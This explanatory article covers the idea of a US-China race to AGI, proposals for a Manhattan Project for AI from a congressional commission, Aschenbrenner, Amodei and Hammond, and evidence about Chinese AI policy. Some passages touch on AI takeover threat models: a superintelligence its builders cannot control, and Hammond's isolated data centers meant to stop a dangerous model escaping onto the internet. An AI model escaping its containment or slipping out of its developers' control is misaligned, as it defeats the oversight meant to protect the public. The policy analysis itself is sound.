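# Self-fulfilling race rhetoric and calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

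## What is an AGI race, and how could talk start one?

An AGI race is a contest between states to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The states are almost always the United States and China. Since 2024, a US congressional commission and several widely read essayists have urged Washington to build AGI in a crash program, a state-directed effort with priority for money, chips and talent. They argue that China will otherwise build it first. Critics answer that China was not running such a race and that an American declaration could start one. Much of the disagreement depends on a few ideas about what happens after AI reaches human level.

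### From AGI to superintelligence

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. Experts disagree about when AI might surpass people. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in the paper, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many specialists now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

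Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classed takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days), according to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book. Governments need only a coarser division, based on whether institutions have time to react. A takeoff of months or less is fast, because that is too short to negotiate a treaty, and one of many years is slow. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to leave institutions that time.

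To argue that AI could advance quickly, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). While people do the research, optimization power grows only as fast as hiring and budgets allow. Past a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement increases the effort going into the next. If recalcitrance does not rise much, growth becomes explosive.

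Grace was unconvinced, and thought the weakest step was the assumption that crossover would come soon. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them only 0.05 percent of their time, and such a weak feedback builds slowly. Since Grace wrote in 2014, AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably the early stage of the loop that Bostrom described.

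### Why second place looks intolerable

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Bostrom coined this term too, to describe a lead sufficient for "complete world domination".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers think a fast takeoff would produce such a lead. AI systems would take over most AI research. Progress would then depend on how good those systems were, so whoever had the better ones would improve faster, and a small gap would widen where it would normally close. The leader would use the same systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation or missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could then easily disarm everyone else and shut down their AI programs for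 good. This assumes that the leader keeps control of its own superintelligence, which many researchers doubt.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to illustrate how a short lead in AI could become a large military advantage. A coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years beat Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a state two or three years behind would face a technological gap about as large as Iraq's.

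How much a lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. With a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead equals only five years of ordinary progress, and it would take about a fortyfold speed-up for it to equal twenty. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of the contest, represents the benefit of finishing first as a number called the Winner's Advantage. It ranges from 0, where finishing first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Most technologies presumably sit low on that scale. A government that expects a fast takeoff to give the winner a decisive advantage will put AGI close to 1, and will accept expenses and dangers that it would never accept for a bigger share of the chip market. The model has a separate term for the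 harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, which can exceed 1 because extinction would be worse than anything a state could lose to a rival.

Many people doubt the chain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a decisive advantage would probably require quickly gaining a lead large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that rivals who saw this coming might resort to sabotage or missile strikes first. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, points out that the United States was vastly stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. Paul Christiano, commenting under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such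 change. The crux seems to be whether change will be that fast.

A government acts on its takeoff belief, meaning its estimate of how soon and how fast takeoff will come and how much power it will give the leader. If two governments believed the leader would gain a decisive advantage, they would race just as hard whether or not they were right.

### The project everyone invokes

The Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946, was the American program, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it, and private companies did much of the construction under contract. Few other wartime projects had as strong a claim on scarce materials and skilled people, and its directors hid its purpose from most of Congress and most of the workforce. Scientists, several of them refugees from Hitler's Europe, had pressed for the project because they feared Germany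 would build a bomb first. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence team in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. People who invoke the project today draw on its urgency, public funding, priority over other work and, above all, its enemy. Its secrecy is harder to copy. The committees that recommended an atomic bomb in 1941 did so in confidence, though information about the project still leaked to Moscow, whereas the 2024 commission published its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in a public report.

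### Competing in AI and racing to AGI

A state racing to AGI believes that one kind of system, once built, will determine who dominates, and so it puts getting there first above other uses of the same resources. Ordinary competition in AI is broader and resembles competition in cars or steel. States subsidize chip factories, try to sell their models abroad, and push their own firms and hospitals to use the technology. One state is usually ahead and benefits from it, but nobody expects the contest to end on a particular day.

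An indifferent rival is a state that could compete for AGI but has not made reaching it first a national goal. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without upending the balance of power between states. A government that held this view would be an indifferent rival, because it would have strong reasons to compete in AI but none to launch a crash program. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* draws a similar contrast between an American preoccupation with AGI and the several other contests that China has entered.

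*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further and denies that there is any finish line. It argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader's advances often help its competitors catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The release was enough to show competitors that the approach was effective, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on know-how that nobody can download. The chipmaking exception is a large one because AI runs on the chips those machines make, so the paper's argument is stronger for algorithms than for computing power. Arbel and Tokson also accept that AI capable of improving itself could make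 a lead last, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder this.

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a more conditional answer in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He argues that who got the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, mattered as much in the Cold War. So whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon greater than the bomb, and on whether the rivalry between the United States and China is more like the Second World War or the Cold War.

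Public language often blurs the difference between competing in AI and racing to build AGI. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, describes "a race to achieve global dominance", but the prizes it lists are setting technical standards and gaining economic and military benefits, which a leader in any strategic industry would hope for. Mateusz finds the same ambiguity in most American talk of an AI race before 2024. This ambiguity makes evidence hard to interpret. A new Chinese data center or national AI plan shows that China is competing, which nobody disputes, but a satellite photograph of the data center can't show whether it could be
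 used for a bid for superintelligence or for a few thousand factory-inspection systems.

### How a false belief comes true

The critics' central idea comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behavior, which then makes the false idea true. His example was an imaginary bank that was sound in 1932. An unusual line forms at the tellers' windows, a rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their savings before others do. Within two days the bank fails. The rumor was false when it began, but anyone who spread it could point to the failure as proof of having been right.

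Merton also mentioned two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable" and stockpile arms against each other until that belief helps cause the war. Critics of race rhetoric, meaning public statements that a country is or must be in a contest to reach AGI first, believe the same thing is happening with AGI.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned Merton's definition into a stricter test that applies fairly easily to AGI. Washington would believe that Beijing is racing and launch a crash program, and that program would cause Beijing to launch its own. This counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Here, that means Beijing would have stayed indifferent if Washington had thought it was indifferent. At least some of those involved must also misread the sequence and take Beijing's program as a sign that it had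 intended to race from the start. But the record would look nearly the same if Beijing had been racing anyway and Washington had noticed.

Biggs does not require the first belief to be false. Sometimes there is no fact for it to be wrong about. If police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may be pointless to ask whether the crowd was peaceful underneath. The question that matters is whether it would have gone home if the police had not charged. A government that has not yet made up its mind about AGI is in a similar position.

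The bank run is an imperfect model because an American program leads to a Chinese one only if people in Beijing decide to respond, while withdrawals empty the vault whatever the manager thinks. The usual explanation of why they might respond is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Both states can end up less secure than when they began, even if neither wants a conflict.

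Arbel and Tokson think that race talk creates such a dilemma, because rivals read each burst of investment as a sign of aggressive intent, and their response then becomes further evidence that the race is real. But Merton noted an opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so much that it doesn't come true. A forecast of an AGI race could conceivably frighten both governments into restraint.

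### Four claims to judge separately

Critics of race rhetoric often tell all this as a single story made up of four claims. A person can accept one claim without accepting the next.

- **The rival was not racing.** This is a claim about Chinese policy, and evidence about budgets, plans and the use of chips can settle a good part of it. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".
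- **Talk can change that.** Here the question is one of mechanism. Chinese leaders might hear American speeches as salesmanship and ignore them, or might answer only to actual programs and export bans. The claim could be true even if no such change has ever happened.
- **Talk has changed it.** This is history, and the hardest of the four to establish, because other things push the same way. Aschenbrenner expects the leaps in AI capability themselves, together with the money pouring into the industry, to wake Beijing up. If China speeds up after both a speech and a breakthrough, the speech may have had little to do with it.
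- **Silence or secrecy would serve a state better.** Someone could grant everything above and still reject this. A government that says nothing gives its rival less to react to, but it also gives up the chance to warn or reassure, and a secret program that came to light might alarm the rival more than any speech.

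## Who has called for a national AGI crash program, and what did they propose?

The most official call came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member advisory body that Congress created in 2000. Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch afterwards, as commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, and then sends Congress a report with nonbinding recommendations.

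### The commission's recommendation

On November 19, 2024, the commission released a report with 32 recommendations. An AGI program topped the list, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), the commission asks Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" with the goal of "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

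The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of that is the usual meaning of AGI, but the second half is closer to superintelligence, so it is unclear which of the two Congress would be paying for. (The Washington Times (2024) quoted the same sentence with "usurp" in place of "surpass".)

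The commission then recommended two actions to Congress. One was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and a company deciding whether to build a data center would want a longer commitment. Private contractors would do the building, as they did in the 1940s.

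The other was a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the US government tell suppliers whose orders to fill first. Orders rated "DO" go ahead of commercial orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a handful of programs, such as the Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine. The commission wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase broad enough to cover chips, cooling equipment and perhaps transformers. Manufacturers would have to fill the AGI project's orders before those from cloud companies or carmakers. But the rating binds only companies under American jurisdiction, and the chapter notes that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

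The proposal includes little else. The commission gave no budget or deadline, and it did not discuss how to keep the resulting system under control, who would own it, or whether the work would be secret. The next recommendation in the same list, on Chinese involvement in American biotechnology, is more specific and names five kinds of company and institution that Congress should cover.

Kuiken gave a few more details a few months later, in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Kuiken argued that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken also cited the space race and the Apollo program, a rather different precedent from the Manhattan Project. NASA ran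 Apollo in public, and coming second to the moon hurt the Soviet Union's prestige but not its security.

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave Reuters a historical reason, saying that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The commission opens the chapter with the same idea, arguing that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip that balance and collect the economic benefits far into the century.

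This argument is about technology in general. The commissioners did not explain why AGI in particular would reward the first to build it, and their recommendation does not mention takeoff or a decisive strategic advantage. They did not describe a close contest either, reporting that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success". They cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The chapter does show that Beijing has run national technology drives before, including Project 596, which produced a Chinese atomic bomb in 1964. Critics soon pointed out that none of this was evidence of a Chinese drive for AGI.

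### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a fuller case five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. It runs to about 165 pages and tries to give the reasons missing from the commission's recommendation, which takes up less than half a page.

Aschenbrenner's essay starts by forecasting that AI could be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 if recent trends continued. By his reckoning, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high school student between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Another four years of both trends could bring a second jump of the same size. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, objected that this timetable was built on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.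 The forecast has held up fairly well so far, however. In May 2026, Dubach (2026) reviewed the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on track.

Aschenbrenner argues that takeoff would be fast once AI can do AI research, because companies could run enough copies to equal a hundred million researchers on computers they would already own. He thinks those copies could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence and the decisive military advantage illustrated by the Gulf War comparison.

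Aschenbrenner thought China could compete to build AGI, although many Americans in 2024 believed that export controls on chips had put it out of contention. He argued that China could already make usable, if less efficient, AI chips and was far better at building power plants, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thought China could steal what it lacked, because security at American labs was so poor that Chinese intelligence could take the key algorithms, and later the trained models, without much trouble. The essay assumes that the Chinese Communist Party has not yet recognized the importance of AGI, but that it will, and that it will then make an extraordinary effort to compete.

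So Aschenbrenner saw China in 2024 as close to what section one called an indifferent rival, and his critics agree. But they disagree with him about what would end that indifference. Aschenbrenner thinks the technology itself will, so in his view American speeches hardly matter. His essay offers less evidence for this prediction about Chinese leaders than for its claims about chips and power plants.

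In *The Project*, near the end of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't be trusted with superintelligence, because they can't protect it from a determined foreign intelligence service and because competition pushes them to cut corners on safety. Aschenbrenner also argues that a system with the military power of a nuclear arsenal should answer to an elected president bound by law rather than to the head of a startup. The essay is partly advice and partly a forecast. Aschenbrenner, who professes a general dislike of government meddling in technology, expects the US government to take over in some form by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone recommends it.

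Aschenbrenner imagines the government takeover working something like the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin. The leading labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Close allies would join, as Britain and Canada joined the Manhattan Project. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain. A much larger group of countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits in return for not building their own superintelligence.

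Aschenbrenner argues in the essay that all this would provide time to work on safety. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than its makers, and Aschenbrenner, who worked on that problem at OpenAI, thinks a takeoff is the worst time to rush. A country two months ahead of its rival could not stop to check its work without risking its lead, but one two years ahead could spend six months on safety research and still finish first. It could also offer the rival a deal from a position of strength. Many safety researchers doubt that a government with such a lead would use it that way.

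Without a fast takeoff, a lead of a year or two would not decide very much. If China stays indifferent, most of the case for urgency disappears, but part of the case for government control remains, since a private company could still misuse a superintelligence or lose control of it. But the US government would then have no reason to rush, and a slow, supervised program would make more sense than a crash program.

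### A coalition of democracies, and a project for safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something looser in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei called it an "entente", a term borrowed from a RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the lead to gain military superiority. Meanwhile, it would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until the holdouts were isolated and had good reason to give in. In the best case, Amodei wrote, this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position that democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

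Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's main premise, that it matters enormously who builds AGI first and that it must not be an autocracy. But his entente plan has no central laboratory, and it doesn't merge or nationalize the companies. Governments mostly work on the conditions around the companies, through export controls, alliances and defense contracts. The plan also seems hard to carry out quietly. Export controls are public, and an offer to share benefits works only if other countries hear about it, so Beijing would know that it was the target.

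The phrase "Manhattan Project" was used before either essay, for a nearly opposite purpose. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* in Politico in May 2023. Hammond saw an arms race developing among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and wanted the government to stop it by bringing the companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules. The companies' experts would also help the government build its own data centers, probably under the Department of Energy, cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. Companies would have to train and test their riskiest models there. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work, and federal agencies could train models securely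 for their own needs.

Hammond's plan borrows the secure site and the gathering of talent from the Manhattan Project, but competition with China is not its main motive. A government could carry out most of it without announcing that it meant to beat anyone, though a foreign intelligence service that saw the United States gathering its best AI researchers in guarded facilities might not believe the official explanation.

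| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would pay | How open it would be | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC, 2024 | The executive branch, through contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies | Congress; no amount given | Proposed in public; secrecy of the work not discussed | Getting AGI first |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The US government, with the leading labs merged into one effort | Congress, in the trillions of dollars | Research at secure sites; peaceful benefits shared with other countries | Reaching superintelligence with enough of a lead to spend some on safety |
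| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition of democratic governments, with private companies building the models | Not stated; private investors already pay for the models | A public strategy; chips withheld from adversaries, benefits offered to countries that join | Military superiority for democracies, then wider support for democracy |
| Hammond, 2023 | The federal government, probably the Department of Energy, with the leading labs taking part | The federal government | Isolated data centers; some models open to outside scientists | Making dangerous models safe to study and ending the race among companies |

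Only the first two of these are crash programs for AGI in the full sense.

### What governments did

When Dubach checked the essay's political predictions in May 2026, the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and there was no coordinated coalition of democracies. The US government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, for any such project. It had loosened its export controls, although Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted them tighter. Dubach considers this verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028 or later.

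The Trump administration did adopt the language of a race. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, lists more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of them remove obstacles for private companies or encourage people to use their products. The plan calls for faster permits for data centers, training for electricians and technicians, wider adoption of AI in government and industry, and exports of American AI systems to allies.

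The administration's plan contains no state program to build AGI and leaves the building and most of the spending to private industry. A few of its items would fit into a crash program, including high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, stricter enforcement of chip export controls, and research into making AI systems easier to interpret and control. But the plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including anyone in China. A government that expected a decisive advantage from being first would hardly want its companies to publish their work.

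The Genesis Mission comes closer, at least on the surface. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It is run by the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and whose laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Trump directed the department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform for training scientific AI models and running AI agents that can design and test experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December 2025, two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part.

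By July 2026, commitments to the Genesis Mission had passed $5 billion, which is large for a science program but small compared with the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner puts the peak-year cost of both the Manhattan and Apollo programs at 0.4 percent of American economic output, or about $100 billion a year today. Genesis's commitments over its first eight months total about a twentieth of that.

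Genesis differs more in its goal and organization than in its funding. It aims to use AI to speed up science and engineering, and the department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It can succeed without anyone reaching AGI. The companies that signed agreements remain competitors and still build their most advanced models in their own data centers. The mission's structure probably owes more to Hammond's idea than to the commission's, since it combines government computers under the Department of Energy with private expertise and work for outside scientists. But it lacks Hammond's requirement that companies bring their riskiest models inside for testing.

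A reader in Beijing might well give more weight to the order's wording than to its budget. The order begins by placing the United States in a race for global technology dominance, and a platform built to train models for fusion research could train other kinds of models too. The European Commission chose a less warlike comparison in February 2025, when it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centers and likened the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states share.

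### The commission moves on

The USCC itself has not publicly renewed its call for an AGI program. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, ten of which the commission's members chose as the most important. Of those ten, nine are public, and none of them calls for an AGI program. The tenth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex and may or may not concern AGI.

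For AI, the commission now concentrated on chips. It wanted Washington to require tracking technology in advanced chips. It also wanted the most powerful exportable chips to be rented to China through the cloud rather than sold, so that American companies could see who was using them and cut off access. The language of 2024 reappeared in its recommendation on quantum computing. The commission proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and warned that being first could have irreversible strategic consequences, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. For this recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build such a machine and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This presumption is hard to disprove, since it is consistent with both visible activity and a lack of it.

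In March 2026 the commission's staff examined China's AI strategy in the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but it focuses on how China gains from giving models away. Chinese factories that adopt open models produce industrial data, which helps developers improve the next systems. Open models also take less computing power to deploy, so the staff warned that controls on the chips used for training might not stop China from building this advantage. A press release about a companion glossary, the USCC's *Plain English Guide AI Tech Stack*, described the two countries as following "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". That description differs sharply from the idea of a race toward a single goal, which the commission had earlier asked Congress to enter.

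By August, a national data strategy had become the commission's most important recommendation, Kuiken told Reuters, according to the Shanghai news site 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). Kuiken had just led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years and complained of a cool reception. In the same article, Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, attributed this to Beijing's view of the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

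The USCC's next annual report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), appeared on November 18, 2026. Its chapters include one on data and one on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI program. The commission wants independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like the DX rating of 2024, this certification would reserve scarce parts for American use, but it would not give priority to a national project.

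New people do not explain the change. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, two commissioners Axios had interviewed about the AGI proposal in early 2025, were the commission's chair and vice chair by November 2026. They may have concluded that private companies were already racing toward AGI without a federal program, or found other dangers more pressing. The idea may also survive in the classified recommendation of 2025.

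Elsewhere in Washington, support for staying ahead in AI remained strong in 2026, but the best-known proposals stopped short of a state project. At a June hearing, lawmakers from both parties backed keeping the American lead, as Quaggin (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. The same month, a commission assembled by the Atlantic Council called for a new model of partnership between government and companies in *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026). It cited the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as proof that one was needed.

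In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models with a section of recommendations headed "Build the American Alternative". The investigators found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model could match them at the price. The chairmen compared the problem to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. House investigators warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing it.

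## Is China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI", and Reuters printed the claim without challenge. The commission's call for a crash program makes little sense without that claim. On the day the commission's report was released, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched it for supporting evidence. Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

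Lovely also found technical errors. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched with a model called GPT-3.5). It confused the chatbot with the models that power it when comparing systems, and it called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also wrote that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text", apparently a garbled version of a definition from the consulting firm McKinsey.

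A commission could make these errors, such as confusing ChatGPT with GPT-4, and still be right about China, and it might have seen intelligence that it could not publish. But it was asking Congress for a wartime effort based on a claim it had not supported, and the errors make that claim harder to take on trust. Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI, but argued that the report should have included any solid evidence of it.

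Lovely cited as a precedent the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

### Gwern's comment

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, replied to Lovely on the forum LessWrong, and Lovely added the comment to the article. Much of the comment relays what the physicist Steve Hsu said after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Hsu had predicted for years that China would overtake the West in science, so Gwern was struck that Hsu found no interest in China in an AI arms race. China's leaders were more concerned about chips, Taiwan and an aging population. Nobody wanted to risk a career by spending a billion dollars on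 one training run without explicit approval from the top. Hsu sensed a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it a few years later and sell it for less. Gwern compared this to BYD, the Chinese carmaker, following Tesla into electric cars.

Lovely showed only that the commission lacked evidence. Gwern's comment adds a reason why a capable state might choose not to race. That reason is testable, because a country following this strategy should spend much less than the leader and stay a short distance behind. The comment is less reassuring about how long China would stay indifferent. Hsu also thought Chinese science was extremely good at large follow-up projects once the government had set a clear target. This is one visitor's impression, reported secondhand, and it predates the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which changed the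 discussion in China.

Gwern also asked what the point of winning would be. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China. Xi Jinping realizes his mistake and declares a national emergency, and other countries start their own programs, now that they know AGI is possible. The Americans could spend their year sabotaging Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, selling China a license, or enjoying rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubted that advocates of a race had chosen any of these, and thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no real bomb programs. The question is hardest for someone who expects a slow takeoff, because a year's lead would then decide little.

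### What the state has planned

Americans who say that China is racing often cite the AI plan that China's State Council published in 2017, which set the goal of making the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Lovely compares the plan's 2030 target for the AI industry, 1 trillion yuan (about $190 billion in 2024 dollars), with a forecast of $827 billion for the world market that year. The target was less than a quarter of the forecast. It was ambitious industrial policy, but people who expected AGI to transform the economy would have chosen a much larger number. China may have reached the target already. In July 2026, *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), on the website of the state broadcaster (央视网), put the core industries of China's "intelligent economy" at more than a trillion yuan, though that category may be broader than the one used in 2017.

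The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is the Chinese government's most detailed national strategy for AI. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to bring a technology into every industry. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) summarizes the goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

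The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor, and has a full chapter on computing power. On AGI, the plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to a particular approach. The government has set a percentage and a date for AI adoption, but the phrase on AGI has neither.

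The phrase may also mean less in Chinese than in English. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. The AI researcher Zeng Yi defined AGI similarly in an interview that China Daily excerpted in February 2026, calling it an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence. Zeng was far more worried about superintelligence, which might develop its own consciousness and be harder to control. An official who promises to explore paths to 通用人工智能 could mean pursuing superintelligence or developing better software for factories.

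The Chinese state does pay some attention to AGI. Some local governments have announced policies under that name, and the capital has a Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think that an AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world. A program built on their ideas would need robots as well as data centers, so American analysts who count chips might underestimate it.

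### Chips and money

A crash program takes resources away from other uses, so where China's AI chips go is better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than the wording of its plans. Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, which any serious state attempt to build AGI using the American approach would need.

Officials are involved in building data centers. A national project called "East Data, West Computing" steers data centers toward inland regions with plenty of renewable energy. The city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). At the precision normally used to train AI, that is roughly the output of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. American companies, by comparison, are deploying hundreds of thousands of AI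 chips. The city of Beijing also wants "token factories", which earn money by running models for customers (a token is the small unit of text that a model processes).

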